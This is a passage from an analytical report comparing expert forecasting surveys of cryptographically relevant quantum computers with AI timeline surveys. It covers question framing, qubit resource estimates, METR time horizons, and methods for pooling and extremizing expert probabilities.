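| Chance within 10 years | 10% | Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Years until a 90% chance | 50 |

Both forms are ways to get points on the same probability curve. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% within 20 years should write "50%" in the fixed-years form and "20 years" in the fixed-probabilities form. But the median answer puts the 50% chance at 40 years in the fixed-years form and at 20 in the fixed-probabilities form. The 10% chance also comes twice as late in the fixed-years form, at 10 years instead of 5. When Grace and colleagues pool each group's curves separately, the chance reaches 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years group and 17 years in the other.

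The vagueness of HLMI can't be the whole reason, because the same thing happens with a single familiar job, retail sales. The median answer in the fixed-years group gave even odds that the job would be automated within 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents gave an earlier date for even odds.

Zhang and colleagues found the effect again in 2019, using a different definition. Respondents who got the fixed-probabilities form of the question gave timelines 57% shorter than the other respondents did. In a statistical model that also included people's backgrounds, only the form of the question significantly predicted their answers.

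None of these surveys establishes why the form of the question matters so much. Most respondents probably work out a view on the spot, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. If they are given a list of years, they may start with a low percentage and raise it cautiously, whichever years are listed. To name a year for 90%, they must first suppose that the event is almost certain to happen, and they may then pick a year within a lifetime. This would produce the observed difference, but nobody has tested it.

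No one has shown which form of the question is more accurate. Grace and colleagues say they don't know and give both equal weight, so their headline date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057. They also tried an indirect method, asking respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they joined it. At the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. That is close to the fixed-probabilities answer, but it applies to individual areas, and a machine that does every task can't exist until the slowest area gets there. A better test would use the survey's 39 narrower tasks, because respondents dated those in both forms too and some of the dates have now passed.

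Mosca and Piani use only the fixed-years form, so an AI survey modeled on theirs would produce the later dates associated with that form. Their own results may also be skewed late. In the 2024 edition, the probability reached 50% after 13 to 18 years. If quantum experts responded to the form as AI researchers do, the other form would have given about 7 to 9 years. Quantum experts may well be less affected by the wording, because they have a definite machine in mind and have thought about it for years, but the result for retail sales work is a reason not to assume so.

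### Short timeframes and "never"

The shortest timeframe in the quantum survey is 5 years. That suits quantum computing, where most respondents in 2024 put the five-year chance below 1%. In the AI survey, half of the people who answered the fixed-probabilities form thought the chance of HLMI would reach 10% within 5 years, and about 15% thought it would do so within 2. About 15% thought it would reach 50% within 7. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years. If Mosca and Piani's five questions were asked about AGI, someone sure it would arrive next year would give the same answers as someone sure it would arrive in four years.

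AI can also progress a lot between annual surveys. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a human. LEAP's spring 2026 wave was open for three weeks. When it opened, the record at an 80% success rate was an hour and a half, and before it closed, METR had reported a model at just over three hours.

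Respondents need a way to say that the event will never happen, and the quantum survey doesn't offer one. The fixed-probabilities form is even more awkward, because it asks everyone for the year when the chance reaches 90%, including people who think it never gets that high. In the 2023 AI survey, some people wrote "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years, which four such entries among nearly 900 answers would produce.

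Four is suspiciously low, because when LEAP's organisers asked separately whether AGI would arrive before 2100, the median expert gave a 20% chance that it would not. LEAP used different definitions and respondents, and "not before 2100" isn't the same as "never". Still, respondents seem much more willing to express this doubt when the questionnaire gives them a way to.

### Drawing a curve through three points

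Mosca and Piani can average the answers at each timeframe, but Grace and colleagues first have to fit a curve to each person's answers, because half of their respondents gave years for set probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for set years. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability of arrival around time t is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). Adding up these probabilities from the present onwards gives a curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone who fits such a curve assumes the event will eventually happen. A gamma curve therefore can't represent the view of a respondent who sees a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives.

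A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. The median answers about HLMI fit well. A curve that passes through 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 reaches 90% at about 53 years, and the median answer was 50. For some individual respondents the fit is poor. Adamczewski shows one who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%, or about 7,000 to 1.

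Part of the problem is how the fit measures error. Grace and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities, so a 10-point error counts the same at 90% as at 50%. Near 100%, however, 10 points can be the difference between real doubt and near-certainty. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which is −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)] summed over the three points, where p is the probability the respondent gave and q is the curve's value at the same point. This loss becomes very large when q is close to 100% and p is not. He informally estimates that squared error gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers.

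Still, the pooled curve hardly changes when he switches to the log loss or replaces the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points. Most of the individual fits were acceptable to begin with. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on the headline date, though it matters for estimating what a particular researcher believes.

Extending the answers beyond the last year in the questionnaire is a more serious problem. In the fixed-years form, the last FAOL question covered the next 50 years, up to 2073, and the median answer was 10%. The headline date for a 50% chance, 2116, is 43 years later. For most people in that half of the sample, the upper part of the curve comes from the fitting procedure, not from their answers. The same method gives an 80% chance of FAOL by 2843. Trying other families of curves can't show whether such dates are meaningful, because every family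 has to extend the same answers.

### What an AI questionnaire would have to change

Someone adapting Mosca and Piani's questionnaire to AI would first have to define the event being forecast. The 39 narrower tasks in the AI Impacts surveys, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop, are a useful start. But Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year of deciding to try, and nobody can check that unless a laboratory does try. A public test would be closer to the factoring question. For example, a system on general sale might have to complete 90% of 200 bookkeeping jobs that an accounting body had kept secret, for no more than a bookkeeper's fee. A second test could cover plumbing.

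Such events, however, are narrower than what governments want to know about, and no collection of them is equivalent to HLMI. The organisers could also keep a broad question, provided they specify whether physical work counts, how much the machine may cost, whether it must be in use, and who decides whether it has arrived. If a panel decides, the organisers should ask respondents separately how likely it is that a majority of the panel will agree that the event has happened, and how likely it is that the event will in fact have happened.

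AI surveys should put each form of the question to a random half of the sample and publish a curve for each form. The AI field has thousands of possible respondents, but the quantum survey, with 26, is too small for this. If those 26 were split into two groups of 13 and their answers were as spread out as those of 2024, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. In the AI survey the two forms differed by about 20 points at 20 years, so an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed among 26 people.

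The fixed-years half would need extra timeframes of one, two and three years, the same list of timeframes for every milestone, and a separate question about "never". (The AI Impacts surveys go up to 40 years for HLMI but 50 for FAOL because of a mistake in an early round, which the organisers kept for consistency.) With a common list, the organisers could average that half's answers directly and fit curves only to compare the two halves.

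An online questionnaire could also flag contradictions while the respondent can still fix them. In 2023, 196 people gave probabilities that fell as the period grew longer, and Grace and colleagues had to discard those answers. The questionnaire could also calculate the year by which a person's answers imply a 50% chance, and show it for confirmation. A researcher who had given a 50% chance within the next 40 years would see "2066" and could change her answer if that was later than she meant.

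## Whether a known engineering path makes the estimates better

Clear wording ensures that respondents answer the same question, but they also need to know something that bears on the answer. Quantum experts seem to be better off in this respect than AI researchers, which suggests an argument against copying Mosca and Piani's survey for AI:

1. Quantum experts can measure how far today's machines are from one that would break RSA-2048.
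2. That measurement makes their probabilities better.
3. AI researchers have no such measure of the distance to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or artificial general intelligence (AGI).
4. So averaging experts' probabilities may be sound for quantum computers, but it is unsound for AI.

An engineering roadmap can either inform experts' estimates for quantum computers or bias them. An expert who compares a company's planned qubit counts with the number an attack needs is using evidence. But one who remembers "2030" from a company's slide and answers "2032" may only be showing anchoring, a bias in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. Readers can't tell from the questionnaire which of these an expert did.

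### How far away the machine is

A resource estimate calculates how many qubits and how much running time a quantum computer would need to break a given code. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) gives a good example. Gidney, who works at Google, starts from an algorithm that needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion operations of the most resource-intensive kind. He assumes hardware that makes one error per thousand operations and completes a round of error correction every microsecond. During a 12-hour run, the logical qubits have about 70 trillion opportunities to fail. If the probability of failure at each one is 10^−15, about 93% of runs finish without an error.

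That failure probability determines how many physical qubits he needs. In the surface code, a standard method of error correction, each logical qubit takes up a square patch of 1,352 physical ones. Gidney stores the 1,280 logical qubits that are mostly idle more densely, at 430 physical qubits each. The other 131 get full patches, and the workspace takes 170,352 more:

1,280 × 430 + 131 × 1,352 + 170,352 = 897,864

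He reports this as "less than a million" to leave some slack. The attack takes about ten runs, or five days in all.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) made the same hardware assumptions six years earlier, so the drop from 20 million physical qubits to under a million came entirely from theory. Researchers had widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number takes at least n logical qubits, because the arithmetic seemed to need a register that long. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher showed that slightly more than n/2 would do, but their method took about a thousand times as many operations. Gidney then eliminated most of the extra operations. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) attributes the fall in logical qubits, from about 6,200 to about 1,400, to this work.

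Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of physical qubits tenfold again without changing his physical assumptions. Nine months later, in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) changed some of those assumptions and estimated 94,000 physical qubits. They kept his error rate and speed but replaced the surface code with codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. These codes need connections between qubits that are not neighbours on the chip. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, points out that each qubit would have to connect to ten others, and that nobody has yet shown even seven connections per qubit on a superconducting device. Webster and colleagues also leave the fast decoder for later work. This is the program, run on an ordinary computer, that has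 to interpret the error checks while the quantum computer runs.

The company Alice & Bob has an even lower estimate. It builds "cat qubits", which strongly suppress bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that 22,593 of these qubits would be enough. They assume that bit flips practically never happen during the computation, so a qubit would have to go about 100 years between flips. They acknowledge that this is far beyond anything measured so far. If a qubit flipped about once an hour, the computation would need roughly 45,000 qubits.

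Most of these headline machines would not count in the quantum survey, which requires the answer within 24 hours, so the table also gives the size of a machine that would meet the limit. Webster and colleagues calculate a one-day version themselves. For the other designs, the last column assumes that the runs are shared among five copies of Gidney's machine or four copies of the cat-qubit machine.

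| Estimate | Headline number of qubits | Running time | Qubits for an attack in about a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surface code, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 20 million or fewer |
| Surface code, 2025 | 900,000 | 5 days | 4.5 million |
| Denser codes, February 2026 | 94,000 | up to a month | 381,000 |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3 days | 90,000 |

Gidney's improvement was therefore closer to fivefold than twentyfold for the survey's target. The time limit matters even more for slow hardware such as neutral-atom machines, which may need a thousand times as long for each round of error correction. At that speed and the same error rate, Webster and colleagues list no configuration that finishes in a day, and even a one-month attack takes 9.5 million qubits. Designs tailored to neutral atoms can need far fewer qubits. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum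 for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists one from Caltech with as few as 10,000, but a qubit count without a running time isn't enough to tell whether the machine would pass the survey's test.

Today's machines have only about a thousand physical qubits. *Quantum Horizon* also gives the largest number of logical qubits demonstrated so far, up to 96 in a system from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. The remaining gap is larger than the difference between 96 and the 1,400 needed for the attack, because the attack also has to get through billions of operations without an error. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a machine without error correction manages thousands. They propose an intermediate test, an attack on an obsolete 512-bit code that would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. An ordinary computer can already break that code, but the quantum attack would use every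 component of the attack on RSA-2048.

Mosca and Piani refer readers to the published roadmaps of Google, IBM, Quantinuum and QuEra as further evidence. These companies are building different kinds of machine, so there are several possible engineering paths to a quantum computer. In 2024 the survey's respondents rated superconducting circuits only slightly ahead of cold atoms as a way to reach 100 logical qubits within ten years. One of them, the Innsbruck physicist Tracy Northup, expected that a successful computer "may look quite different" from today's systems. The roadmaps are also plans, published by companies that want to impress investors.

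### From a distance to a date

A distance gives a date only if one also knows the speed. Sevilla and Riedel estimated the speed from the records that superconducting machines had set between 2007 and 2020. They combined the number of physical qubits, N, and the error rate, p, into a single score, which approximates how many logical qubits the machine could support:

score = N × [4 × log(√10 × p / 10^−18) / log(0.01 / p) + 1]^−2

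Here 0.01 is the error rate above which the surface code stops working, and 10^−18 is their target error rate for a logical qubit. If p is 0.001, the bracket equals 63, so each logical qubit requires 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits. They took breaking RSA-2048 to require 4,100 logical qubits, or about 16 million physical qubits at that value of p.

They then extended the trends in record qubit counts and record error rates as steady exponentials. The median date for the attack was early 2050, with a 90% range from mid-2039 to mid-2058. They considered this optimistic because it assumed that error rates would keep falling exponentially and ignored the trade-off between the number of qubits and their quality. When they fitted the model to early data and used it to predict later records, nine of ten results fell inside its 90% ranges. That is encouraging, but the longest test covered only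 a few years. Starting the data in 2014 instead of 2007 gave much earlier dates. Mosca and Piani also object that the field is too young for its past progress to be a reliable guide.

A new resource estimate can move the model's median date by years. On the median path, the score reaches 1 in early 2030 and 4,100 in early 2050, so it doubles about every 20 months. Replacing 16 million physical qubits with the 381,000 of the one-day Pinnacle design saves 5.4 doublings, or nine years, which moves the median date from early 2050 to early 2041 although nobody has built a better machine. This is rough arithmetic on a trend that ended in 2020, but a nine-year error in the distance to the goal is large for a survey whose main timeframe is ten years.

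Quantum experts can therefore measure how far current machines are from the goal, and they agree on the unit and on what would count as success. That distance is provisional because the estimated requirement changes, but the revisions have mostly been downward, so experts can allow for more of them. Gidney quotes a saying among cryptographers that "attacks always get better", and a careful respondent would expect the requirement to keep falling.

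### Whether the measurement improves the probabilities

No cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists yet, so the experts' probabilities can only be judged by indirect signs. If the experts share good evidence, their answers should be fairly close together, change only when there is news, and depend little on the wording of the question.

The answers vary widely. In 2024, four of the 32 respondents put the ten-year chance below 1%, and two put it above 95%. The standard deviation was about 32 percentage points. The most it could have been with the same average is 44 points, if every respondent had answered either 0% or 100%.

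The comments suggest that the respondents disagreed more about how fast the field will progress than about how far it has to go. One called the gap between current machines and the requirement "enormous" and put the chance of closing it within ten years near zero, but added that progress could accelerate suddenly. Elham Kashefi, chief scientist of Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre, pointed to better circuits and error-correcting codes and thought the timeline "could suddenly shift". Mosca and Piani also asked what might delay the machine beyond 30 years or prevent it. Respondents worried much more about ordinary technical difficulties than about unknown physics. A resource estimate can't show how long those difficulties will take to overcome.

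Knowing how far current machines are from the requirement probably helps with short-range estimates. In 2024 the largest machines had about a thousand qubits, and the standard estimate of the number required was still 20 million. At least 22 of the 32 respondents put the five-year chance below 5%, but only 15 put the ten-year chance that low. Knowing the requirement lets people rule out early dates with some confidence, but it helps less with the middle of the probability curve, where most of the disagreement is.

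Estimates in the quantum survey have been more stable than those in the AI surveys. Mosca and Piani compared what respondents had said in different years about the same calendar date and found the answers roughly consistent, especially among people who had taken part throughout. The AI researchers' date for HLMI moved 13 years between two surveys held a year apart, though the AI field had unusually big news in that year. Stability is also a weak sign of accuracy, since a respondent who doesn't follow the research can give a very stable answer.

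Specialists can also react differently to the same news. In January 2025, Bashiri (2025), in *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*, announced that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security now thought CRQCs were likely to exist within 16 years, instead of 20, largely because of Google's results on error correction. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein replied in the same email discussion that his median for the first public attack had always been 2032, a date on which he had made public bets in 2014, 2017 and 2023. Based on the trend, he had expected a result like Google's at about that time. The office's figure is a date by which the machine will probably exist and Bernstein's is a median, but Google's results changed only the office's estimate.

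Gidney's paper of May 2025 allows a similar check on the survey panel. According to Ivezic, respondents to the next survey singled it out as potentially transformative. On Sevilla and Riedel's trend, the new requirement would bring the date forward by about seven years, or about three with the 24-hour limit, but the panel's date for even odds came forward by only about a year and a half. Some respondents may have expected such a paper sooner or later, as Bernstein might have, and others may give resource estimates little weight. Either way, they do not base their probabilities on the latest requirement alone.

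The survey can't show whether quantum experts are less sensitive to wording, because it has only ever used one form of the question.

Ivezic goes further in favoring measurement and doubts that a survey is still worth much. The 2025 respondents answered before the Pinnacle design and Google's new estimates for elliptic-curve codes came out, so part of their evidence was out of date by the time the results reached readers. He prefers to track nine technical capabilities directly and update his assessment with each new result. This is a good way to track how much engineering remains, but to turn that into a date, someone still has to judge how fast each capability will improve, and the survey respondents disagree about that.

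The claim that measurement improves the probabilities is plausible for the next five years and unproven beyond them. The organisers could test it fairly simply by asking each respondent how many physical qubits they think the attack will need, as well as when someone will build the machine. If people who agreed on the number also gave similar dates, that would suggest measurement was influencing their estimates.

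### What AI researchers can measure

AI researchers can estimate how much computing power goes into training a model and how fast that amount is growing. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, relate computing power and data to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. These laws have worked well enough for companies to plan expensive training runs around them. But nobody knows how low a system's loss would have to be before it could run a company or fold laundry.

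METR's task time horizon comes closer to measuring useful ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with more than a hundred software tasks and the time skilled people take to complete them. For each model, the evaluators fit a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers, puts this horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

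This doesn't mean that the model can do any five-hour job half the time, because the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Task lengths are based on the times of people who, like new employees, started without background knowledge. Even within the set, length is only a rough guide to difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

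The trend is steep and, for technology forecasting, regular. METR found that an exponential fitted the data for 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. The rate is less certain. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's updated figures, contrasts the original doubling time of seven months with about three and a half months for recent models. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, every measure showed acceleration except an index built from a test called WeirdML. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions.

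AI researchers have no agreed way to get from these measures to the target. Shor's algorithm and the theory of error correction together specify a machine that could break RSA-2048, but no theory specifies what time horizon would be sufficient for HLMI. AI also has no equivalent of the 512-bit test attack, a smaller task that would exercise every part of the larger one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to model the missing link for a narrower target, the "automated coder". This is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model simulates how computing power and research progress raise AI ability, and estimates when that ability will reach the required level. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved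 from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

The model first based the required level on METR's time horizon, but nobody could say which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. Later in 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to set the level, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates for Kokotajlo, but he had chosen the inputs for each. A colleague whose dates were later said the biggest difference in their overall judgement of the automated coder came from "vibes" about how progress in coding agents would continue.

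### One extrapolation with several thresholds

The basic calculation starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4.83 hours in December 2025. If the time horizon doubles every D months, it reaches H hours after D × log₂(H / 4.83) months. The table gives the dates for four plausible thresholds for an automated coder, counting 2,000 working hours to the year.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
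| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working week (40 hours) | 3.0 | September 2027 | November 2026 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.1 | December 2028 | June 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 8.7 | January 2031 | June 2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 12.0 | December 2032 | June 2029 |

The same starting point gives dates from late 2026 to the end of 2032. Raising the threshold tenfold adds 23 months on the slower trend and 12 on the faster one. METR's measurements can't easily show which trend is right. By December 2026 the slower trend would reach about 16 hours and the faster one about 52, but METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

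The choice of success rate and type of task matters at least as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts time horizons at the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The forecast is years to decades at a 50% success rate, but only hours or days at 90%. A working year is eight doublings longer than a working day, which amounts to between two and five years on the trends in the table.

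These dates are less sensitive to the threshold than the quantum dates are, because AI is improving much faster on its own scale. A 500-fold difference between thresholds moves the AI date by about five years at most, while a 43-fold cut in the number of qubits moved Sevilla and Riedel's date by nine. If everyone agreed that a sufficiently long time horizon would be enough, there would be some hope of settling how long it must be.

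AI researchers can measure the speed of progress quite well, arguably better than quantum experts can, so it is too strong to say that they have no measure. But people don't agree on what time horizon would amount to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), since a model could do ten-year programming projects and still fail at work that needs hands or the trust of colleagues. For a narrower target, such as an 80% time horizon of eight hours on a published set of tasks, researchers know both the speed of progress and the endpoint.

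### When AI does some of the research

Extrapolating from past progress assumes that researchers will keep working much as they did before. AI could make that assumption false in both fields, but in different ways.

In quantum computing, AI is likely to reduce the number of qubits needed to break encryption sooner than it improves the hardware. That number fell from 20 million to under a million through mathematics alone, and a capable model can do mathematics without a laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI have already found weaknesses in ordinary cryptography while testing unreleased models, so it would not be very surprising if such a model found a quantum attack that needs less hardware. AI can also help with chip design and control software, but better chips will take longer because someone still has to make, cool and test each one. A roadmap based on hardware milestones might therefore stay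 on schedule while the number of qubits needed falls.

If better AI models help engineers build the next ones sooner, the doubling time of the time horizon should get shorter, and all the dates in the table would be too late. The AI Futures Project includes this feedback loop in its model. The size of the effect depends on inputs that are hard to observe, such as how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. Shortages of chips or good training data could lengthen the doubling time.

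The contrast between quantum computing and AI would weaken if AI did most of the quantum research. The physics of error correction would still hold, so the quantum target would keep its clear definition. But how fast the field approached that target would depend partly on AI progress, which quantum physicists have no special knowledge of.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Averaging could suit AI timelines even if AI researchers knew much less than quantum experts, because an average combines whatever the respondents know. If they know little, the result should be a wide distribution, which is a good answer to a hard question. If there were a complete roadmap, including how long every step would take, nobody would need a survey.

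The lack of a roadmap does matter if respondents give narrow ranges anyway, or if they all rely on the same unstated guess. Suppose most of an AI panel assumes that a one-month time horizon is enough for an automated coder. Their dates will agree closely, and the average will look well supported. If the assumption is wrong, averaging can't correct it, because the errors are all in the same direction. The same could happen to a quantum panel that had read the same resource estimate, but critics can challenge that assumption because it is published.

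An AI survey could reveal such assumptions by asking for them separately. For example, a respondent might see a 30% chance that no time horizon will be enough for an automated coder, and split the other 70% equally between a required horizon of one working month and one of ten working years. If she also considers the two doubling times equally likely, the table gives four dates, each with a probability of 17.5%. Her cumulative probability of arrival is then 17.5% by June 2027, 35% by December 2028, 52.5% by June 2029 and 70% by December 2032, after which it stays at 70%. A colleague who thinks these dates are too early can say whether he disagrees with the required horizon, the doubling times or the 30%.

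## Ways of combining the experts' probabilities

The organisers have to choose a rule for combining the experts' answers. Three common rules, applied to the 2024 answers about quantum computers, give chances of 14%, 17.5% and 26.5% that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) will arrive within 10 years. Mosca and Piani use the rule that gives 26.5%.

### Four rules

Suppose N experts give the probabilities p_1 to p_N for the same event and timeframe.

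- The linear pool is the arithmetic mean, (p_1 + … + p_N) / N.
- The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle ones if N is even.
- The odds pool turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), and takes their geometric mean, O = (o_1 × … × o_N)^(1/N). The pooled probability is O / (1 + O).
- Averaging years works sideways. If t_i(q) is the year in which expert i's curve reaches the probability q, the pooled curve reaches q in the year (t_1(q) + … + t_N(q)) / N.

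The odds pool is much more sensitive to very small probabilities than the linear pool. In an example from Adamczewski, one expert says 10% and another says 1%. The linear pool is 5.5% and the odds pool is 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the linear pool drops only slightly, to 5.05%, but the odds pool drops to 1%.

The next table shows the results of applying three of the rules to the 2024 answers about quantum computers, counting each answer as the midpoint of its bin (0.5%, 3%, 17.5%, 50%, 82.5%, 97% or 99.5%).

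| Rule | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 9.7% | 26.5% | 50.5% | 71.1% | 84.7% |
| Median | 0.5% | 17.5% | 50% | 82.5% | 89.8% |
| Odds pool | 2.3% | 13.8% | 51.5% | 83.3% | 92.8% |

When the 32 answers for 10 years are ranked, the 16th and 17th are both "unlikely", which is counted as 17.5%, so the median is 17.5%. The odds range from 1:199 for the four lowest answers to about 32:1 for the two highest. The geometric mean of all 32 odds is 0.16, which converts to a probability of 0.16 / 1.16, or 14%.

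The combined probability reaches 50% at about 15 years under all three rules, so the choice of rule doesn't matter to a newspaper that reports only that date. The results differ more at short and long horizons. At five years, the linear pool gives a probability about four times as high as the odds pool does and nearly twenty times as high as the median. That difference matters a good deal to a bank worried about an early machine.

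The odds pool doesn't work when anyone answers 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero whatever the other experts said. Mosca and Piani's pessimistic assignment turns "extremely unlikely" into 0%, and four people chose that answer for 10 years, so the pessimistic odds pool would be 0%. For 15 years, one of the 32 respondents chose "extremely unlikely" and another chose "extremely likely", which the optimistic assignment turns into 100%. Those two answers alone would make the band between the two curves run from 0% to 100%.

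Analysts can replace the zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on which number they choose. Replacing 0% with 0.1% gives a pessimistic ten-year figure of 5%, while replacing it with 0.001% gives 3%.

Averaging years has a similar weakness, because some people think the event may never happen. The engineer who expects the town to run out of money has no year in which the tunnel reaches a 50% chance of being open, so the three engineers have no average year. In the 2023 AI survey, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. The median is the only way of combining years that Adamczewski could get to work. Taking the median over years also gives the same curve as taking it over probabilities, because if half of the experts' curves are above 30% in 2040, then half of the experts reached 30% before 2040.

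### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

The linear pool has a flaw that adding respondents doesn't fix. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that if two or more forecasters are each well calibrated but don't always agree, any weighted average of their probabilities is miscalibrated, because it stays too close to the middle.

If two experts start at 50% on a question and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that favours "yes" by 4 to 1, each will say 80%, and the average of their probabilities will also be 80%. But combining the two pieces of evidence multiplies the even starting odds by 4 twice, giving 16 to 1, or 94%.

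| The experts' answers | Questions | Average | Events that happen | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% and 80% | 34 | 80% | 32 | 94% |
| 80% and 20% | 32 | 50% | 16 | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 34 | 20% | 2 | 6% |

Each expert alone is perfectly calibrated. The first, for example, says 80% on 50 of the questions, and 40 of those events happen. The average is wrong only when the two agree, because averaging doesn't account for their different reasons for agreeing.

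A short calculation shows why this happens in general. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let p and r be the two experts' probabilities, and let q be their average. Write E for the average over many questions. Calibration implies that E[pY] = E[p²] and E[rY] = E[r²]. It follows that

E[q(Y − q)] = E[(p − r)²] / 4.

If q were calibrated too, the left side would be zero, but the right side is positive whenever the experts sometimes differ. Events therefore tend to happen more often than q when q is high, and less often when q is low. The error grows with the square of the disagreement. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* makes the same point about larger crowds and proposes dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. Dropping the four highest and four lowest ten-year quantum answers would lower the linear pool from 26.5% to 20%.

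Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extended their result to whole probability curves in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. They showed that linear pooling tends to spread a forecast out. For an arrival date, that means too much probability on very early and very late years.

But the extra spread is useful if the individual experts are overconfident. Someone who is sure that a machine will arrive between 2034 and 2037 has probably drawn too narrow a curve, and averaging it with other people's curves widens it. Stephen Hora showed in 2004 that a linear pool can be better calibrated than its members when they tend to be overconfident, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research. So the theorem counts against the linear pool only if the experts are fairly well calibrated, and nobody can check that for CRQC dates.

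### When to push the average away from 50%

If an average is too cautious, the obvious remedy is to make it bolder. Forecasters call this extremizing. A common formula replaces the average p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

which raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so 80% becomes 94%, the right answer for the two experts with separate evidence. If both had read the same report, 80% would already be right, and a should be 1.

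An analyst can't tell from the answers alone which case applies. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin, and two forecasters who each see it land heads give a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed one. The combined probability is 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched different flips of that coin.

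*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) tested the formula on a forecasting tournament with about 2,000 participants. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average of (p − Y)², which is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. On 80 questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, the best value of *a* for people who rated themselves expert was 2.43, which reduced the Brier score of their average from 0.187 to 0.148. For the less expert half, the best value was 3.08, which reduced the score from 0.196 to 0.139.

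Baron and colleagues give two explanations. A forecaster who knows that she has seen only part of the evidence sensibly stays closer to 50%, although the group has seen more. Random error also pulls the mean towards 50%, because someone whose true estimate is 99% can err downwards by a lot but upwards by only one percentage point. The second effect doesn't affect the median, which needed a smaller adjustment away from 50% (1.78 for the experts).

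These values came from the same questions that Baron and colleagues used to measure the improvement, so they may make the method look better than it is. Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the 2020 extrapolation of quantum hardware, had the same worry and, in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021), tried a value that Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived from theory. Their derivation assumes that each additional forecaster adds less new information than the last, and the value approaches 1.73 for large groups. On 899 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the linear pool had a Brier score of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the odds pool 0.130. Extremizing the odds pool with the theoretical value lowered its score to 0.126, as good as the score from the best value chosen in hindsight.

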